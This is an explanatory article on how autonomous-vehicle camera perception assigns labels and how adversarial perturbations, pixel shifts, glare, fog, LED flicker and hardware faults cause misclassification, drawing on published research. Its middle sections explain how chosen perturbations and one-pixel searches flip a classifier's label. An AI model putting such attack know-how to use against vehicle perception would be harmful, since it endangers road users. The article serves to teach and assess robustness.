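# How pixel-level errors become wrong labels in autonomous systems, and which of them endanger people

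## How a machine turns an image into a label and a label into an action

An autonomous system is a machine that acts on its own sensor readings without waiting for a person's command. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones, and security cameras that raise an alarm by themselves. Most rely on cameras, which supply only numbers, a few for each point in the image. Before a car can brake for a pedestrian, software has to use those numbers to detect the pedestrian, roughly locate them, and work out which way they are moving. The sensors and software that do this make up the perception system. The class the software assigns, such as "pedestrian" or "road", is a label.

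Accounts of the process differ in how many stages they divide it into. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) describes sensing, perception and control. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages, with prediction and planning as separate stages. The flow is the same in both, and it is easiest to learn by following one frame. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb ahead.

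### From light to numbers

Light from the street passes through the camera's lens and falls on a grid of light-sensitive elements. Each element turns the light into a voltage, and circuits amplify that voltage and convert it to a number, usually one row of the grid at a time. The elements register brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filters. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the camera pipeline in autonomous vehicles, describes the most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, which repeats a two-by-two block of two green filters, one red and one blue. Car cameras often have clear filters in place of some of the coloured ones.

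A finished colour picture needs a red, a green and a blue value at every point, but a sensor behind a Bayer mosaic measures only one of them at each point. The image signal processor, a chip or program that prepares the picture, estimates the other two from neighbouring elements, so two thirds of the numbers in the picture are estimates. An uncorrected dead element would spoil the estimates around it as well as its own value. That is a good reason to repair defects before filling in the colours, the order used in *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data. The processor may also remove noise, narrow the range of brightness, sharpen, crop and compress. Kühr and colleagues point out that software further along often uses the finished picture to set the camera's exposure, so a bright light in one frame can affect how the camera records the next.

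A 1,920 by 1,080 frame contains about two million pixels, stored as about six million numbers. A pedestrian some way off may cover well under a thousand of those pixels.

### From numbers to a label

The program that does most of the labelling today is a neural network, a long series of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers run the network on large numbers of images that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure nudges the weights until the outputs agree with the labels. Given a new image, the network produces one score for each class it knows from training. A function named softmax then turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i*, then

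*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the scores for our pedestrian are 4 for "pedestrian", 3 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pole". Softmax converts these to 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the label is "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.705. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all three would not change the result. The gap between the top two scores is called the margin, and here it is 1. Any change to the picture that raises "cyclist" by more than 1 relative to "pedestrian" therefore flips the label. A picture altered on purpose to cause a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

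The confidence value of 0.705 may not match the label's actual chance of being right. Doubling all three scores, to 8, 6 and 2, keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.88. A network that did this to every image would be more confident but no better at recognising pedestrians. Yatbaz and colleagues warn that these values "may not be realistic" and describe several remedies, including recalibrating the values afterwards and comparing the outputs of several models. Softmax also divides a total of 1 among the available classes, so an object unlike anything in the training data still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) mentions networks that assign high confidence to detections of pedestrians floating in mid-air.

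Plain image classification assigns one class to the whole image without locating anything in it, which is good enough for a cropped picture of a traffic sign. Object detection gives each object a class and a location, usually a rectangular box around it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, producing a map of the frame that might show road, pavement and a patch of "person" at the kerb. This map follows outlines far better than a box does, but it doesn't separate objects of the same class, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder appear as one patch. In the standard design that Pavlitska and colleagues analyse, perception passes a list of detected objects or a segmentation map to the planner, the software that chooses a path and a speed.

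### From a label to the brakes

A single labelled frame doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is moving, so tracking software compares the pedestrian's box with the boxes from earlier frames and keeps a record, called a track, of the pedestrian's position and speed. Many vehicles also combine camera data with data from other sensors at about this point, which is called sensor fusion. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, assigns three-dimensional shape to lidar (laser ranging), speed to radar, and the reading of signs and traffic-light colours to cameras. Lidar or radar data can therefore contradict camera data about whether something solid is in the road, but hardly about whether a light is red.

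Next the software predicts where each tracked object will go. A wrong label can make this prediction wrong even if the position is perfect. For example, software that mistakes a pedestrian at the kerb for a pole won't anticipate that the pedestrian may well step out. Tracking matters as much as the label. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly and killed her. The planner uses the predicted movements to pick a path and speed for the car, and a controller converts them into steering and braking.

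Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that a human driver who takes one second to react at 30 miles per hour needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. The car covers more than 13 of those metres before braking begins, so every extra tenth of a second spent reaching the right label adds another 1.3 metres. Automated vehicles have a similar delay, and the paper cites average reaction times between 0.82 and 0.93 seconds for test vehicles in California.

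### What counts as an error

The term "pixel-level error" can mean a wrong input value, as when glare, a scratched lens or a faulty sensor element changes the numbers that the network receives. It can also mean a wrong output label, as when a segmentation network marks the pixels of a pedestrian's legs as "road". Either can happen without the other, since a network may label an image correctly despite thousands of corrupted pixels or mislabel an image that has none. A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify because the camera accurately records a sign that has itself been altered.

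Software that detects and tracks objects commonly makes five kinds of error. A *missed object* is in the street but absent from the output. Detectors normally discard anything below a set confidence. Vassilev and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.20 for stop signs, so their detector would discard a real sign that scored 0.19 in fog. A *false object* is one the software reports where none exists, and a familiar result is phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply for it. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed objects but lets through more false ones, and raising it does the opposite. In a *confusion between classes*, the software gives a real object the wrong label. Some confusions are harmless, since a car will still leave room for a van labelled as a truck. But mistaking a pedestrian for a stationary object, an example from Vassilev and colleagues, can lead directly to the wrong manoeuvre.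 They also include errors of position and of tracking, where the label may be right but the car misjudges the object's distance or movement.

### Who is driving

What happens after an error depends partly on whether a person is supposed to be watching. The engineering body SAE International sets the standard vocabulary in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, a feature might keep the car in its lane or hold its distance from the car in front; at Level 2, it does both at once. Both levels are driver assistance, which the human must supervise constantly. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving when these features are on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A driver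 who stops watching the road is negligent but is still the driver.

Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system can prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, must drive without human help within set conditions, and Level 5 removes those conditions. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another. Automatic emergency braking also depends on perception, but it has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and does not drive.

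### Models that go straight from images to a path

The chain described so far is modular. Separate programs do separate jobs, and an engineer can inspect what passes between them, but an error in one program can cause errors in the next. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the design's faults, and Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Many developers have moved towards end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands as a single task. In training, the correction for a bad path passes back through the whole network, "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

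End-to-end models do not always give up labels. Some skip perception as a separate task, while others, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), also learn to detect objects, segment the scene and estimate depth. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its system end to end but keeps explicit objects and road elements inside it, and that a separate layer checks each proposed path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports the view of Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo also warns that models running purely from pixels to steering risk failures nobody can explain. Explaining such failures is a real difficulty, though Waymo has a commercial interest in pointing it out.

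Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, looked for something like a label inside a model that never outputs one. The small research model takes a single front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended turn, proposes 50 paths and picks one. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They then edited the images and changed nothing else. In one scene, turning a green light red shifted a small set of features and changed the chosen path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path.

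So the model has features that respond to lights and signs, but they are only weakly linked to its behaviour. Turning up individual features by hand changed braking in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. All of these tests used recorded images, with no car responding to the model's output.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that take vehicle positions and maps as input, not camera images, and found that these models form internal forecasts of where other vehicles will go. In near-collisions, the forecasts often formed too late. Replacing wrong forecasts with correct ones moved the model's internal plan towards a safer path, which is decent evidence that an unseen internal mistake can spoil a plan much as a visible wrong label does. Other internal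 patterns may be harder to name. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports that end-to-end models frequently rely on learned correlations that have no causal connection to the driving situation. An end-to-end car can therefore still miss a red light, but its log may not contain a wrong "green" label.

### Reading a crash record

This matters most when people want to know why a system failed. Suppose a car in low sun runs into a parked truck. Glare may have saturated the pixels, the network may have missed the truck in a usable image, or the network may have labelled the truck correctly and later software dropped the track or planned no braking. A bystander would see the same crash in each case. Yatbaz and colleagues separate the first two failures by cause, noting that sensors fail because of broken hardware or outside conditions such as weather, whereas a perception network can fail simply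 because nothing similar was in its training data.

An account of any incident should therefore say whether the record ties the harm to corrupted input, a wrong label, or what later software did with a label. A driver's inattention bears on who should have caught the error, not on where it arose. If the record supports none of the three, the cause remains undetermined, even if the crash closely resembles a failure produced in a laboratory.

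## How a small change in the image changes the label

A change in the image changes the label only if it reduces the margin to zero. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the margin was 1. How much the margin shrinks depends far more on the pattern of the change than on its size.

### The margin as a sum

Write *x* for the list of numbers that make up the image and *m*(*x*) for the margin. Raising one of those numbers slightly moves the margin slightly, either up or down. The change in the margin per unit of change in input number *i* is one entry of the gradient, *g*ᵢ. If a perturbation adds δᵢ to each input, the new margin is roughly

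*m*(*x* + δ) ≈ *m*(*x*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ

The sum on the right is a first-order approximation of the change, which would be exact if the network were linear. In a real network, the approximation tends to get worse as the perturbation grows.

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every gradient entry has a size of 0.002, some positive and some negative. Suppose also that a perturbation moves every input by 2/255, two brightness steps in an ordinary image file and too little for most people to notice. If each input moves in whichever direction lowers the margin, every term in the sum has the same sign, and the margin drops by

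150,528 × 0.002 × 2/255 ≈ 2.4

If the direction of each change is random, most of the terms cancel. A sum of *n* random signs typically comes to about √*n*, which is 388 here, so the margin moves by about 388 × 0.002 × 2/255, or 0.006. The chosen pattern changes every input by the same amount as the random noise but moves the margin 388 times as far. That is enough to eliminate a margin of 2, which the noise would barely change. A pattern half as strong, which changes each input by a single brightness step, would eliminate the pedestrian's margin of 1.

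The 0.002 is a realistic size. Developers usually start training from random weights, scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that in most standard designs this scaling makes the typical gradient entry shrink as 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. For the image above, 1/√*d* is 0.0026. The entries shrink more slowly than their number grows, so the largest effect a chosen pattern can have grows as √*d*, and doubling an image's width and height doubles it. The proof covers networks before training, but in experiments the same dependence on image size persisted after training, and only strong constraints on the gradients weakened it.

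Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the amount of random noise needed to flip a label with the smallest perturbation that flips it. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, the noise must again be about √*d* times as large, or roughly 400 times for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If an attacker can use only *m* randomly picked directions but can combine them freely, the perturbation must be about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the smallest one, so control over 1% of the directions cuts the factor from 400 to 10. A mostly random pattern can therefore still change the label if a small part of it is deliberate. On four trained networks, the formula was accurate to within about 10% on average.

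Because the effects of random noise largely cancel out, training a network on noisy images gives it almost no protection against perturbations chosen to cause errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added. It mislabelled 86% to 90% of digits carrying a chosen perturbation, about as many as a network trained without noise (89%). Training on chosen perturbations instead reduced the error rate to 18%.

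The 0.006 applies only to random changes, meaning ones that are independent at every pixel, like the grain in a picture taken in poor light. Fog, glare and a smeared lens change whole regions of the image together, so their terms need not cancel.

### Changing one pixel

In this linear approximation, changing a single pixel barely changes the margin. Each of the pixel's three numbers can change by at most 1, the full range, so the margin can change by at most 3 × 0.002, or 0.006. One pixel can then flip a label only if the margin was already tiny, the network's sensitivity is concentrated on a few pixels, or the response stops being linear when a pixel changes a lot.

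Changing a single pixel can change the label a neural network gives an image. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made this result famous, using an evolutionary search to choose the pixel and its new colour. The search starts with random candidates, each a position and a colour, combines them into new candidates, and keeps those that push the network's output further towards a wrong label. It uses the probabilities the network reports and doesn't need access to the network's weights.

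In the best-known result, changing one pixel was enough to change the label for 68.36% of images. That figure is an average over three networks on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels square in ten classes. Many of the Kaggle pictures contain blur, rotation or stray bad pixels, and the test included some that the networks had already mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-10, using only correctly labelled pictures, the rates were between 22.6% and 35.2%. On ImageNet, the search succeeded for 16.04% of 150 photographs. The network was AlexNet, a 2012 design that labelled only 57% of the unaltered test photographs correctly.

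These results matter more as history than for assessing current risk. One pixel is a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the search changed it drastically, by 123 to 158 brightness steps per colour on average. The search also ran the network between 12,400 and 25,600 times per image, and a moving camera does not keep the same view long enough for that. The study is still useful as evidence about how networks work.

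Small margins partly explain why one-pixel attacks succeed. The success rate was highest on the Kaggle pictures, where the networks were less accurate and less confident. The label changed easily from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to car, as expected if the runner-up class has to be close behind. Picture size also matters. CIFAR-10 images have 49 times fewer inputs than the image in the worked example, so by the 1/√*d* rule each input has seven times the weight, but one pixel can still move the margin by only about 0.05. Small sensitivities spread evenly across the inputs therefore cannot explain a result shown by Su and colleagues, in which one-pixel changes could move a picture of a dog into any of the nine other classes, each with a confidence near 100%.

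Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced how the change spreads inside a network. They ran the original and altered pictures through ResNet, a widely used design with many layers, and subtracted one picture's internal activity from the other's at every layer. The resulting "propagation maps" show the difference starting at one spot and widening. In a successful attack, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

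Spreading alone does not explain the flip, because some failed attempts spread just as strongly, including one that lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. On average, the spreading looked much the same across 318 successes and 682 failures. This makes sense in terms of the margin, since even a large disturbance inside the network leaves the label unchanged unless it raises the runner-up's score relative to the winner's.

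When the researchers applied a successful change to an adjacent pixel instead, it still changed the label 31.3% of the time on ResNet, compared with 3.1% at a random position. Each unit in such a network computes its value from a small patch of the image, and neighbouring pixels mostly share the same patches. The weakness therefore seems to lie in certain patches rather than individual pixels, which supports the idea that the network's sensitivity is concentrated in parts of the image.

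The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often an accidental bad pixel might change the label. The search succeeded on about 33% of the pictures, and a random position worked for 3.1% of those, or about one picture in a hundred overall. This is probably too high for a faulty sensor element in a car, because the pictures were tiny and a search chose the colour.

### Moving the picture by one pixel

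The whole picture from a camera on a moving vehicle shifts constantly, even without an attacker. Designers had good reason to think this harmless because convolutional networks, the standard type for images in the 2010s, apply the same pattern detectors at every position, and their training usually includes randomly shifted crops of each picture.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, without searching for a harmful direction, and checked whether the label changed. When they first shrank the photograph and set it on a black background, the label changed up to 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, which look more like the training pictures, three common network designs changed their labels 5% to 14% of the time.

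One cause is subsampling. To save computation, networks discard positions between layers, often keeping only every second one. If a detector responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, a network that keeps the even positions registers a wheel at position 10 but misses the same wheel at position 11. The standard remedy is to blur before discarding, so that no detail is finer than the remaining grid, but this works only partly in a neural network. In an example from the paper, blurring and subsampling turn a signal and its shifted copy into (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0). The shift doesn't change the total, which is 8 in both cases, but a non-linear step that then sets every value below 5 to zero leaves totals of 0 and 6. Networks with added blurring still changed their labels about 15% of the time in the black-background test.

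The other cause is the way people take photographs. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the dog's face, so a network can do very well in training even if it learns to ignore shifts only in pictures like these. The chance of a changed label was near zero for photographs that closely resembled the training set, but approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops. Nobody composes the frames from a car's camera, so one with a pedestrian near the edge may be closer to the least typical photographs, although the study did not test driving scenes.

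Much larger models have reduced the problem but have not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a crop within a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. They tested the older ResNet-50; ConvNeXt-L, a more recent convolutional network; DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images; and open-CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose label changed.

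| Model | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, about 40%, but it measures changes in the internal representation, not wrong labels. The researchers used that representation to find the most similar photograph in the same class, and for roughly 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed which photograph came up. This may matter when other software uses the representation. Even the rates in the table somewhat overstate the practical harm, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog. But a vehicle's camera captures many frames a second, so with a 2% chance of a flip per shift, a label could flicker often.

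### Why networks respond to patterns people ignore

The calculation explains how many tiny changes add up, but it takes the gradient as given, so it doesn't explain why a network that labels photographs well is so sensitive to patterns that don't resemble anything. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts an early idea that adversarial examples are rare pockets, scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals. Later work counts against this idea because it found that adversarial examples fill dense regions.

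Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Common designs consist largely of linear (straight-line) operations because these are easy to train, and in a linear system with many inputs, small terms add up as in the worked example. Their best evidence is a purely linear classifier, for which this sum is exact. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the chosen direction raised the classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A single step along the gradient also caused errors in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10 it produced an error rate of 87%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 96.6%, so the confidence value did not help identify the errors.

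*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly tests the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which assumes that a network responds linearly to small changes in an image. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and respond exactly linearly within each one. The paper gives a method for finding every region along the line between two images. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. In small networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, the line between them crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. A weaker version of the explanation would need the regions to have similar slopes, but the gradient at the original image differed from those in later regions by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist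 attack were more linear than ordinary ones, which also counts against the explanation.

This can be true even though the experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues closely matched first-order predictions, because the two studies measured different things. The first compared the gradients themselves, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the average damage with what the gradients predicted. A gradient can change a great deal as the image is perturbed and still have pointed in a harmful direction at the start. On that reading, the 2.4 in the worked example gives a reasonable idea of the scale of the danger but is a poor predictor of the exact perturbation at which a given label flips.

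Neither study identifies the source of the harmful directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced them to the training data. The paper defines a feature as any quantity *f*(*x*) that can be computed from an image *x*. Let *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image. A person's outline is probably both useful and robust. Some faint texture might be useful but not robust, and ordinary training still rewards a network for using it.

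In their main experiment, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as a dog marked "cat" or a ship marked "frog". The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations connected the pictures to their new labels, so they must have contained real information about what cats and frogs look like.

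Traces of the visible, robust features could have leaked into the random labels, so the researchers ran a second version in which they relabelled each class as one fixed wrong class. Anything the network learned from the visible shapes would then lower its test score, but it still scored 43.7%. The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often works on another, because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

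These features may not be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. They guessed correctly well above chance on most of the images.

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that other causes might exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much those causes could explain. They attacked one network and then showed the altered picture to four others, identical except for the random numbers used to start their training. If the perturbation carries real information about a class, the other four should change their output too. If only the attacked network changes its output, the perturbation has exploited a quirk of that network's weights, which the paper calls a bug.

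Both fragile features and bugs turned up, in proportions that depended on the size of the change. About 64% of the successful perturbations of 1/255 had almost no effect on the other four networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The effect of bugs was also easier to undo. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label about 86% of the time when the researchers had deliberately made perturbations that did not carry over to other networks. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time after the same changes. Fragile features therefore seem to be the main explanation for perturbations strong enough to survive such changes, and bugs account for many of the very smallest.

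### How much change current models withstand

The same paper gives recent figures for chosen perturbations. The network is again ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker knows all the weights and alters the image in 100 small steps. The table shows how often the network kept the correct label, first with ordinary training and then with robust training, which includes adversarial examples in the training set.

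| Largest change to any input | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

More than a decade after researchers first described the problem, a network with ordinary training still loses nearly all its accuracy when an image is changed by three brightness steps. Robust training greatly reduces this loss, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about six points, and its protection fails as the perturbation grows.

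Filtering the data does not make a network as robust as changing the training does. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network kept 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Their analysis suggests that fragile features had been reintroduced, because robust features are partly made up of fragile ones.

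The percentages come from small pictures and a 2015 design, so they do not transfer to the much larger models now in use. The results for DINOv2 and open-CLIP do not show how larger models handle a deliberately chosen pattern, because they come from shifting the picture, which is a far weaker test. A model that keeps its label through 97.6% of random shifts could still change it after two well-chosen brightness steps.

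The attack in the table also assumes that the attacker knows every weight and can set every number that enters the network. Someone standing beside a road has neither that knowledge nor that control, and can only change what the camera records, using paint, printed material or light. The change has to keep working as the vehicle approaches and the angle and lighting vary.

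## What spoils the image in service: light, weather, dirt and faulty hardware

Camera images can degrade without an attacker, and errors caused by glare or a smear of mud may not cancel out as random noise does. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups the causes by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The origin matters to safety engineers because it determines which standard applies. A damaged lens is a fault under ISO 26262, while fog in front of an undamaged lens comes under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but not well enough.

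### Too much light and too little

A sensor element's output stops rising once it reaches a maximum, which is 255 in an ordinary image file. Low sun or an oncoming headlight can push a whole patch of the picture to that maximum. A white van and the bright sky behind it then have identical values, and no later processing can recover the difference. Light scattering inside the lens also brightens the rest of the frame. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) simulates this by changing each brightness *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.65*x* + 0.35 at the strongest setting. This turns black into dark grey and shrinks every difference in brightness by 35%.

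The most likely error is a missed object. Reflections between lens surfaces can add faint copies of the light source to the image, which a detector may report as real objects. A saturated red traffic light can appear nearly white.

Camera images are noisy in the dark because light arrives as separate photons. If a sensor element collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. In daylight, with 10,000 photons, the variation is 1%. At night, a dark coat might supply 25 photons and the road behind it 30, so the difference between them is no bigger than the random variation. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and a longer exposure blurs moving objects. Noise removal may smooth away the coat's outline too, so a pedestrian tends to merge into the background.

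### Fog, smoke and dust

Fog has a simple standard formula, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use to add fog to simulated driving scenes. A pixel that would have brightness *J* in clear air gets the value

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*)

where *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, *d* the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. Two objects at the same distance receive the same added light, so the contrast between them shrinks by the factor *t*. Visibility is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. For a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre. At 26 metres, the dry-road stopping distance from 30 miles per hour, *t* is about 0.21. A pedestrian who would have been 100 brightness steps darker than the background is now 21 steps darker. A person would still notice that, but a detector's confidence may already have fallen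 below its cut-off. Because *t* falls with distance, fog removes the far objects first, and with them the time to react.

Smoke and dust scatter light in a similar way, but they come in patches, so no single β describes them. A thick patch can completely hide a fire engine. Its edge can also look like the outline of something solid, so the software may report an object that isn't there.

### Water, dirt and movement

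Rain in the air leaves thin streaks across the picture. Drops on the lens or windscreen usually do more damage, because each acts as a small, badly focused lens that distorts the scene behind it. A wet road reflects headlights, and the reflections can hide lane markings or cause false detections. Mud blocks light from the same part of every frame until something removes it. Even a better network could not find a pedestrian hidden behind the mud in a single frame, because no light from the pedestrian reached the sensor.

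Motion blur is worst when the car turns. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the view shifts by 0.4 degrees, or about 13 pixels for a camera that spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away covers only about 18 pixels, so the blur spans most of the pedestrian's width. Such blur can make the system miss an object, misclassify it or misplace its bounding box.

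### Flicker, dead elements and corrupted memory

Many LED traffic lights and vehicle lamps switch on and off faster than people can see. A lamp might pulse 100 times a second, lit for 3 milliseconds and dark for 7 in each cycle. On a bright day a camera might expose for 1 millisecond, and 60% of such exposures would fall entirely within the dark part. A traffic light that human drivers see as red would then look unlit in most frames. Longer exposures avoid this but increase blur and saturation.

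A dead sensor pixel always reads dark, and a "hot" one always reads bright. Judging by the one-pixel experiments, a single faulty pixel would seldom change a label. Losing a row of pixels or a whole camera matters much more. *RESBev* (2026) simulates a crashed camera by blacking out one, two or four of a car's six views, and a lost frame by substituting a picture from another camera. The substitution may be harder to notice, since the picture looks normal but shows the wrong direction.

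Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, usually one small square block at a time. Heavy compression erases the texture of distant objects and creates false edges where blocks meet.

Faults can also occur after the picture is complete, in the memory or processor that runs the network. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In a weight of 0.01, flipping the least significant bit changes the value by about one part in ten million. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which can dominate every score the network produces. Networks that use 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable, since one flip can change a weight by at most half its range. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips. Without it, a corrupted weight affects every frame until the system reloads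 the network, while an error in an intermediate result normally spoils only one frame.

Possenti and colleagues describe two tools for studying such faults. AVFI inserts them into sensor data, networks and hardware in a driving simulator, and DriveFI searches for the faults that reduce safety most. Most training data for fault-detection software still covers bad weather and includes few hardware faults. Possenti and colleagues' own toolkit adds 94 simulated sensor faults, 41 of them for cameras.

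### The same conditions in lidar and radar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its strength is multiplied by exp(−2α*d*), where α corresponds to β. In the fog described above, an object at 26 metres returns about 4% of its clear-air signal. Droplets close to the car also reflect the beam, and Panwar and colleagues replace the real return with a nearer false one wherever the fog's reflection is stronger. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates rain by deleting some lidar points and jittering the rest. For snow, it also adds false points. Lidar works equally well at night because it supplies its own light. It has its own hardware faults, such as a weakening laser or a worn scanning mechanism.

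Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, a hundred or more times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. But radar signals can bounce off several surfaces and produce ghost targets, and a knock that tilts the unit shifts the measured position of everything it detects. Sensor fusion combines radar with other sensors because each type fails in different ways.

### What corruption benchmarks measure

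Corruption benchmarks degrade clean images by known amounts and compare a model's results before and after. Guo and Song credit the approach to ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on common corruptions at graded severities. *DRIVE-C* (2026) does the same for video from forward-facing car cameras, and *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) applies blur, dimming, compression and noise to the camera images that driving models receive.

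*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four newer detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, lose accuracy steadily as mixed corruptions get stronger. *MambaFusion* (2026) lists scores under simulated motion blur of about 11 and 20 out of 100 for two camera-only detectors, and 56 to 74 for systems that add lidar. Blur does not explain the whole gap, because lidar measures distance directly and helps in clear images too.

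Most benchmarks degrade the whole frame, which combines the effect of a worse picture overall with the effect of losing the one object that matters. Guo and Song separated these effects using 691 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Each scene has a road user in the car's path. They placed simulated glare or lens dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the frame. The models they tested build on pretrained language models and turn camera frames directly into a path. A "collision" means that the planned path overlaps where the recorded road user actually went.

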